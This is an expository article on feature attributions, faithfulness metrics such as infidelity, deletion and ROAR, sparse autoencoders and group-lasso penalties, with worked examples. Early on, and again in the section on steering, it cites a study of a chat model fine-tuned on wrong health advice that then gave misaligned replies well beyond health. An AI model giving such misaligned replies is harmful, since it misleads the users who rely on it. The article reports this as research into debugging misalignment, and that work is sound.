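# Structured sparsity and the faithfulness of feature attributions

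## What attributions, faithfulness and sparse features are

A feature attribution is a list of scores, each measuring how much one feature contributed to a particular output of a machine-learning model. A feature may be an input variable, such as a sensor reading, a pixel or a token of text, or a component that researchers have extracted from inside the network. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. Attributions meant for people are usually also sparse, meaning that most scores are zero. Structured sparsity further limits which scores can be nonzero together.

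People tend to want an attribution when an output has gone wrong. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts the hourly electricity use of an office building in India from twelve input variables, including weather (temperature, humidity) and time (hour, day of the week, month). Around Thursday 19 October, the meter readings departed sharply from the predictions. A fault in either the building or the model could have caused this, and a chart of the readings and predictions doesn't show which of the twelve variables might be responsible. The 19th turned out to be a national holiday, and the model lacked the calendar information to allow for it.

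The other case comes from *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which examined a chat model that had been further trained to give inaccurate health information. The damage had spread well beyond health. On certain prompts the model sometimes gave an acceptable reply and sometimes a misaligned one, meaning one at odds with what its developers would want. The natural comparison here is the good reply to the same prompt, since there is no meter reading. Because the prompt is the same for both replies, the more promising candidate causes are inside the model.

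Both are anomalous outputs: they depart from what someone observed or intended. What caused each of them?

### Three ways to score input variables

Write the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number, such as a predicted wattage or the probability of a label. An attribution is then a vector $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one score per input variable. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "nothing in particular" (a black image, say), because blame makes sense only against some alternative. Many of them aim for *completeness*, which requires the scores to add up to the difference the input made:

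$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Scoring each input variable by the slope of $f$ with respect to it is a simple approach, but it fails where the function has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034. A slope-based score therefore makes the only input variable look irrelevant, even though it accounts for the entire increase.

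*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, repairs this by averaging the slope over the whole journey from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The formula averages the slope for input variable $i$ along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies that average by the change in the variable. In the example above, this gives 0.993, the full change. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral well enough.

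Integrated gradients attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each variable an attribution of one half. The baseline $(1,0)$ gives $x_2$ the entire attribution, since only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that neither result is an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

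Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Others later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a class of methods fixed beforehand.

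*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods. Imagine revealing the input variables to the model one at a time in random order. Each time, note how much the expected prediction moves when variable $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

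$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all input variables, $S$ is the set already revealed when $i$ arrives, and $v(S)$ is the prediction given only the variables in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $2^d$ subsets, so exact computation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 input variables, and software samples instead, except for tree-based models. Defining $v(S)$ is a harder problem, because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. One can draw the missing values either independently of the known ones or conditional on them. The two methods agree when the input variables are independent but can differ widely when they are correlated.

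Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. Let $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the full output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller variable along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the variables can change from baseline to input. In either order, the second change raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each variable gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, conceded that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective".

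*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes a different route and fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input in question. It first cuts the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. It then switches random subsets of the pieces off, runs the original model on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on altered inputs that stay close to the original. If $m$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which pieces are on, and $x_m$ the matching input, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

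$$\sum_m \pi_x(m)\,\big(f(x_m) - g(m)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega$ a penalty on complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. For text and images, $\Omega$ simply forbids more than $K$ nonzero coefficients. Finding the best $K$ exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that charges for the sum of the absolute coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero.

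LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces it divides the input into. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will show that the label depends on the tone, because the tone is in all of them.

The three formulas explain why the model predicted $f(x)$, but the building manager wants to know why $f(x)$ differs from the meter reading $y$. None of the formulas contains $y$. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) treats explaining this difference as a separate task that needs its own method.

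### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Different attribution methods give different answers, so choosing between them requires a standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that people often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible explanations of a model's decisions, but they may have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, could mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

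An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights would accurately describe the model. Human ratings of explanations therefore cannot test faithfulness. In their words, if people "understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Human-labelled correct answers cannot test it either, because an explanation must also work for the model's mistakes. This matters most for anomalous outputs, where the mistake is what needs explaining.

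Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so one can always find an input on which it is wrong. It is useful to know how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs. Researchers have proposed several numerical measures of this.

The accuracy of the stand-in model that LIME fits can be a misleading measure of faithfulness. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) shows why with a credit-scoring example. Suppose credit scores track income closely, and most people from some ethnic group in the data have low incomes. The model may have learned to give everyone from that group a low score. A stand-in that uses only income could still match the model's outputs well, and readers would conclude that the model ignores ethnicity. The paper proposes two criteria instead.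 The sign of an attribution score should match the direction in which the input variable moves the output (*qualitative* faithfulness), and its size should match the strength of the effect (*quantitative* faithfulness). For a nonlinear model, both can hold only near the given input.

Another property is *stability*, which means that scores change little when the input changes little. Jacovi and Goldberg list a version of it among the assumptions behind existing tests, namely that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. Potyka and colleagues, however, demand stable scores only where the model itself is stable, because a network's output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change abruptly too. This restriction seems right, at least if the purpose is to learn what the model does, because smooth scores would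 hide the model's abrupt changes.

"What the model did" can mean the outputs it gave or how it computed them. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output on every input receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. That requirement is sensible for the building manager. But it means that integrated gradients over input variables cannot distinguish two internal routes to the same answer, and someone debugging the chat model wants to know which route it took. Finding out requires scoring items inside the network.

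### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token or image patch. That vector is the *activation*, and in a large language model it has thousands of entries. Somewhere in it are the *concepts* the model represents, such as a month, the orientation of a curve or a tone of voice. (The literature usually calls these "features", the same word it uses for input variables.)

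On the standard picture, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation $a$ is then roughly a weighted sum

$$a \approx b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $c_i$ says how strongly the concept is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. If the directions were all at right angles, one could read off any $c_i$ exactly by projecting $a - b$ onto $d_i$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions, however, and models seem to represent far more concepts than that.

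*Superposition* is the hypothesis that the network stores more concepts than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five concepts in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbours are both present at strength 1, projecting onto either one gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. High-dimensional spaces have much more room, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

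The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, explains that interference is then rare and small, and that a nonlinear readout can suppress it, though this slightly shrinks the true values. Under the review's definition, concepts are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one to within a set tolerance.

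So an investigator who looks at one entry of the activation will often find a mixture of unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths $z$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat a$:

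$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one *latent*, a learned unit whose direction is the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. Training minimises

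$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using latents, weighted by $\lambda$. In the classic version, the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 norm). Some versions drop it and have $\sigma$ keep only the $k$ strongest latents. The last term, when present, stops latents from becoming permanently inactive. These dictionaries can be very large, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use one with two million latents.

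Attribution works almost the same way for latents as for input variables. It assigns each latent a score for a chosen output, such as the probability of the misaligned reply. However, the SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, and no term in it depends on what the network does next with the activation. An SAE can therefore achieve a low loss even if its latents don't match the units the network computes with.

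### Why sparsity, and why structure

Sparsity is useful for two largely unrelated reasons. The first is that people need to be able to understand an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that if hundreds or thousands of input variables contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to grasp why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. The second is that when an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same activation, so we need a criterion for choosing one. Choosing the combination with the fewest active latents is reasonable if the network really does use few concepts at a time.

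But this is still a bet, and it can fail in predictable ways when a penalty treats every item separately. Idé and colleagues note the well-known problem that the lasso tends to keep one of several correlated variables more or less at random. In the credit-scoring example, a short explanation could keep income and drop ethnicity only because one of them was enough. The building model encodes the day of the week as separate yes-or-no inputs, and a penalty on single scores may keep the input for Saturday and discard the one for Sunday, even though both encode the same variable. Concepts inside a network also depend on each other. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, so the narrower concept should not be active without the broader one.

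Structured sparsity builds such dependencies into the penalty. *Block sparsity* keeps or drops whole groups, such as all the day-of-week variables. *Hierarchical sparsity* arranges the items in a tree and allows an item to be active only if its parent is. Either will often make an explanation tidier and therefore more plausible. Whether it also brings the explanation closer to what the model did depends on whether the groups and trees come from the model or only from the investigator.

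## How faithfulness is measured

Measurement can partly settle whether a tidy explanation also matches the model. Most tests of faithfulness change the input, run the model again and check whether the output changed as the explanation implied. The tests differ in which input variables are changed, what replaces them and what counts as a good result, and these choices often determine which explanation scores best. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers also use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

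### Infidelity

If an input variable has a score of 3 per unit, then lowering it by half a unit should lower the output by about 1.5. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built a measure on this idea. *Infidelity* is the expected squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\big(\phi^\top \varepsilon - [f(x) - f(x-\varepsilon)]\big)^2\Big].$$

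Here $\varepsilon$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^\top\varepsilon = \sum_i \phi_i\varepsilon_i$ is the predicted drop in the output, and the square bracket holds the actual drop. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero. The investigator chooses the distribution of $\varepsilon$, which might reset one variable at a time to a baseline, reset random subsets, or add noise. (The scores in this formula are rates. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are totals, so one must first divide them by the size of the change in each variable.)

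A short calculation gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Write $\Delta = f(x) - f(x-\varepsilon)$ and expand the square:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \phi^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,\phi \;-\; 2\,\phi^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\Delta] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $\phi$ that never curves downward, so its minimum lies where the gradient is zero, at $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,\phi = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\Delta]$. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives the form that appears in Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*:

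$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,(f(x) - f(x-\varepsilon))\big],$$

provided that the inverse exists, which it doesn't when some input variables only ever change together.

This is the formula for least-squares regression without an intercept. Each perturbation is one row of data, with $\varepsilon$ as the explanatory variables and the drop in output as the response. An attribution that is faithful in this sense consists of the coefficients of this regression. LIME is closely related, since it also fits a linear model to altered inputs.

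The best attribution depends on the perturbations used in the test. Take $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ again, with a baseline of zero. If the test resets one variable at a time, the output falls by 1 each time, and the best attribution is $(1, 1)$, with an infidelity of zero. If it resets each variable independently with probability one half, then $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i^2] = \tfrac12$, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2] = \tfrac14$ and $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\Delta] = \tfrac12$, and the best attribution is $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. This attribution predicts a drop of $\tfrac23$ when one variable is reset and $\tfrac43$ when both are, but the actual drop is 1 in each case. Its infidelity is $\tfrac1{12}$, and no other pair of scores does better, because the two variables interact and separate scores cannot represent that interaction.

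Yeh and colleagues proved that several established methods minimise infidelity, each for a particular kind of perturbation. The slope minimises it for tiny changes to one variable at a time. Occlusion, which records the drop in output when an input is blanked out, minimises it when one variable at a time is set to zero. Shapley values, which are one half each in the example, minimise it when random subsets of variables are set to zero with a certain weighting. An infidelity score therefore favours the method that matches its perturbations. It can show that an attribution predicts the model's response to those perturbations, but not that they were the right ones to consider.

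Yeh and colleagues also point out that the most stable explanation of all is a constant one, which carries no information about the model.

### Removing inputs and keeping them

Many explanations offer no rates to test, only a selection, such as a few highlighted words. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced two measures for these. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, $R$ the selected tokens, $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without them and $x_R$ the selected tokens alone. Then

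$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}(R) = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}(R) = p(x) - p(x_R).$$

A good selection of words has high comprehensiveness, because removing those words hurts the prediction, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the words alone nearly restore it. When a method supplies scores instead of a selection, the benchmark takes the highest-scoring tokens, either as many as human annotators mark on average or the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn. It also tests random scores as a baseline.

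The counterparts for images come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The *deletion* test removes pixels from the most important downwards and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. The *insertion* test starts from a blurred image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. If $R_q$ is the top fraction $q$ of the pixels, the two scores are the areas under the curves:

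$$\mathrm{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(x_{\setminus R_q})\,dq, \qquad \mathrm{insertion} = \int_0^1 p(x_{R_q})\,dq.$$

A good explanation has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. If removed features are replaced in the same way, the deletion area is $p(x)$ minus the comprehensiveness averaged over every length of explanation, and the insertion area is $p(x)$ minus the sufficiency averaged over the same lengths. Petsiuk and colleagues designed the tests to need no human judges, who might mark an explanation down for highlighting the road beneath a car even when the classifier relies on the road.

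All four measures depend only on which items an explanation selects or how it ranks them, so multiplying every score by ten does not affect the measures, though it would greatly increase infidelity. Comprehensiveness also does not account for redundancy. If two sensors report the same temperature, removing one may not change the model's output even though the model relies on it. An explanation that selects the whole input has perfect sufficiency, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same length.

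### When the measures disagree

Suppose a classifier reads the three-word film review "superb, not boring" and gives these probabilities that it is positive:

| Words shown to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, not, boring | 0.95 |
| not, boring | 0.80 |
| superb, boring | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.90 |
| not | 0.40 |

One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "not". For "superb", sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. For "not", sufficiency is 0.55 and comprehensiveness is 0.45. Both calculations are correct, but "superb" has the better (lower) sufficiency score, while "not" has the better (higher) comprehensiveness score. "Superb" alone is almost enough to produce the prediction, but the prediction depends more on "not" because removing it leaves "boring" without a negation.

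*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict at once. Its example is a model with four on-off inputs and an output of 20 when all are on. Turning off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-scoring inputs as the rationale.

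| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The one with zero infidelity scores worst on the other two, because infidelity here changes one input at a time while the other measures change two together, and the inputs interact.

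Shanklin and colleagues compared eight criteria by rewriting each as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some criteria test whether the scores track changes in the output, some whether the output depends on the selected inputs, and some whether the selected inputs are enough to support that output. The researchers conclude that most of the disagreement between criteria isn't measurement error. A list of important inputs leaves unclear what is being claimed about the model, and each criterion tests a different claim. Their argument is conceptual, so it proves that reversals can happen but doesn't estimate how often they happen on real models.

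They advise deciding what the explanation will be used to assert, justifying the choice of test on that basis, and reporting the choice along with the score. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the two combined factors would remove the full 4, and if the lender had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check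 it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but it fails when an applicant has two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty, because changing only one has no effect and both score zero.

For anomalous outputs, this suggests starting with tests of dependence. Someone who asks what caused a bad prediction usually wants to know what change would have prevented it, and comprehensiveness addresses that question more directly than sufficiency does.

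### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removing an input variable means replacing it with something else, which often produces an input unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with grey holes. When the output drops, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new copy of the network, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original model failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

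The choice of replacement can also change which method scores best, even for a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_ix_i + b$. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved this for the deletion test. Setting variable $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_ix_i$, so the best order of removal follows $w_ix_i$, and integrated gradients is among the best methods. Adding random noise to the variable changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, so the best order follows $w_i$, and the plain gradient scores best. On a deep image classifier, the deletion rankings of more than 15 methods also shifted with the replacement. Insertion rankings were steadier, but only because 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, where the score depends mostly on how quickly the image becomes recognisable again. None of the existing replacements in the study both removed the information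 and kept the image natural. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the order of the two best methods on the deletion test also depended on the replacement. That study settled on attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch instead of showing it a substitute.

One remedy is to retrain the network, as Hooker and colleagues do in *remove and retrain* (ROAR). In every training and test image, they delete the pixels that a method ranks highest, then train new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 input variables, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the wrong ranking look good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the variables were gone and the informative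 ones began to disappear. On real photographs, the slope, integrated gradients and a third basic method did as poorly as a random ranking or worse.

ROAR retrains the network after deleting pixels, so it tests a different model from the original. It measures how much information about the label the deleted pixels held, but the original model may not have used that information. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a single attribution, for one anomalous output, is faithful.

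The shape and position of the deleted region can also reveal the answer to a retrained network. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, deleting the pixels that a good explanation marks as important removes the object, but the network can still infer the answer from where the hole is. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on only the outlines of the deleted regions and reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for full images. Their method, *remove and debias* (ROAD), makes the holes hard to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most or the least important pixels are deleted first. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a fixed fill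 colour and 0.61 with their filling. Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the holes were filled this way, so ROAD skips it and needs less than 1% of the computing time.

Shape affects both ROAR and ROAD scores, which matters for structured sparsity. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained networks on the results. Accuracy was 71% when they erased scattered random pixels and 28% when they erased a single random rectangle. Neither pattern contains information about any model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation. Blurring an attribution map, which can't add information about the model either, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. An explanation that keeps or drops whole patches will therefore tend to score well for its shape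 alone. A fair test should compare it with random patches of the same size and shape.

Other researchers try to make the altered inputs similar to the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes training the model on inputs with parts missing. This avoids judging one model by the behaviour of another, but it doesn't help explain a strange output from a model that has already been trained. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method that leaves the detector unchanged and regenerates the video without the content in question, using random deletion of the same number of items as a control. However, a generator that fills gaps realistically may reconstruct the removed information from its surroundings.

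### Tests for learned components

All these tests measure the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a model can produce the same output for an altered image through different internal computations, which insertion and deletion scores do not detect. Claims about latents and other learned components need tests of what happens inside the network.

The measure that takes the least compute is *reconstruction error*, the first term of the sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s training loss, averaged over many activations. Researchers often divide it by the variance of the activations, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Like the rest of that loss, it doesn't measure what the network does next, so an SAE can have a low error while losing a small component that later layers depend on.

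Measuring the *change in the model's loss* repairs this. One runs the language model, swaps the activation $a$ for its reconstruction $\hat a$ at one layer, lets the later layers continue, and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. A common summary is the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\hat a}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

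where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the layer's activation set to zero or to its average. This reference matters as much here as a baseline does for input variables. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3. If zeroing the layer gives a loss of 10, the SAE recovers 96%; if the average activation gives a loss of 6, the same SAE recovers 90%. An average over ordinary text can also hide large errors on the rare outputs that someone wants to explain.

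Reconstruction error and loss depend only on the total $\hat a$, so neither measures how the latents divide it up. One dictionary might represent a golden retriever with a latent for dogs plus a latent for the breed, and another with a single latent covering both. The two dictionaries get the same scores if their totals are the same.

*Ablation* tests individual latents. It removes latent $i$ by replacing the activation $a$ with $a - (z_i - \bar z_i)\,d_i$, where $z_i$ is the latent's strength, $d_i$ its direction, and $\bar z_i$ either zero or its average strength. Subtracting from $a$ rather than from $\hat a$ leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, so any change in the output comes from removing that one contribution. Ablation applies the comprehensiveness test inside the network and has the same weaknesses. The output may not change if another latent carries the same information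 or if later layers compensate, and the altered activation may be one that the network never otherwise produces. Infidelity can also be measured for latents, with $\varepsilon$ as a vector of changes to their strengths.

*Steering* does the opposite of ablation. It adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. If the replies turn formal, that direction can produce formality, but this doesn't show that the latent caused the formal tone of an earlier reply. The model may have several ways to produce a formal tone, and a large enough multiple takes the activations far outside their usual range. Ablating the latent on the reply in question tests an attribution more directly, though steering is a useful check on what a latent means. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it on latents they suspected of causing misaligned replies.

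None of these tests can compare the latents with the true concepts, because nobody has a list of the concepts in a real network. With *synthetic data*, the experimenter makes the list by choosing a set of directions, then decides which are active in each example and adds those up to make artificial activations, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do in *SynthSAEBench*. After training an SAE on these activations, the experimenter can check whether each true direction has a matching latent and whether that latent is active on the right examples. This can expose an SAE that reconstructs well from the wrong units, which reconstruction error and loss can't do. How well the results apply to a language model depends on how closely its activations resemble the artificial ones.

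## How group and tree penalties work

Block and hierarchical sparsity both come from adding a penalty to the problem that produces the scores. Let $L(\phi)$ measure how badly the scores $\phi$ describe the model. Infidelity would do, and so would LIME's weighted squared error. The investigator then solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; L(\phi) + \lambda\,\Omega(\phi),$$

where $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ its strength. The penalties below have kinks, which produce exact zeros but which ordinary gradient descent handles badly. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, instead use a method that alternates two steps. The first is a gradient step on $L$ alone, which leads to some vector $u$. The second replaces $u$ with the vector $v$ that solves

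$$\min_{v}\; \tfrac12\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(v).$$

This *shrinkage step* (or proximal operator) balances staying close to $u$ against reducing the penalty. The full algorithm first multiplies $\lambda$ by the step size, which is 1 in the examples below. The shrinkage step produces all the zeros, so working through it by hand on a few numbers is enough to show how a penalty behaves. Searches for corrections to an anomalous input also use this step.

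### Single items

The lasso penalty is $\Omega(v) = \sum_i |v_i|$, the $\ell_1$ norm. The problem then splits into a separate one for each entry, which is to minimise $\tfrac12(u_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda|v_i|$. If the solution is positive, the derivative $v_i - u_i + \lambda$ must be zero there, so $v_i = u_i - \lambda$, and this is positive only if $u_i > \lambda$. Negative solutions mirror this. When $u_i$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the minimum sits at the kink, which is zero. Together,

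$$v_i = \mathrm{soft}(u_i, \lambda) = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \lambda,\, 0).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the lasso turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$.

The *elastic net* adds a squared term, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum_i v_i^2$. The derivative then has an extra $\mu v_i$, and the solution becomes $\mathrm{soft}(u_i,\lambda)/(1+\mu)$. With $\mu = 1$ the same point goes to $(0.5, 0)$, so the shrinkage step gives the same zeros but smaller nonzero values. The squared term is useful in the full problem when inputs are correlated. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and the output rises by 1 for each unit they rise together. The scores $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ fit equally well and have the same lasso penalty, which is why the lasso selects arbitrarily between such variables. The sum of squares is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the elastic net splits the score evenly.

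That helps only with variables that move together. The building model's yes-or-no inputs for Saturday and Sunday belong together, but they are never both 1, so they are negatively correlated. To keep or drop them as a unit, the investigator has to specify them as a group.

### Whole groups

The *group lasso* replaces the absolute values of single entries with the lengths of blocks:

$$\Omega(v) = \lVert v\rVert_{2,1} = \sum_{g} \lVert v_g\rVert_2 .$$

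Here $v_g$ contains the entries in group $g$, and for now each entry belongs to exactly one group. The penalty is called $\ell_{2,1}$ because it takes the ordinary length ($\ell_2$) of each group and then sums these lengths across groups ($\ell_1$). If every group has one member, the penalty reduces to the lasso.

The derivation follows the same path as before. If a block of the solution is nonzero, the gradient must vanish there:

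$$v_g - u_g + \lambda\,\frac{v_g}{\lVert v_g\rVert_2} = 0 .$$

So $u_g$ is a positive multiple of $v_g$, and the two point in the same direction. Comparing lengths gives $\lVert v_g\rVert_2 = \lVert u_g\rVert_2 - \lambda$, which is possible only if the block was longer than $\lambda$ to begin with. Hence

$$v_g = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert u_g\rVert_2},\, 0\Big)\, u_g .$$

The block $(3, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. With $\lambda = 2$ the factor is about 0.37, which shrinks the block to $(1.10, 0.37)$. Its entries are still in the ratio 3 to 1.

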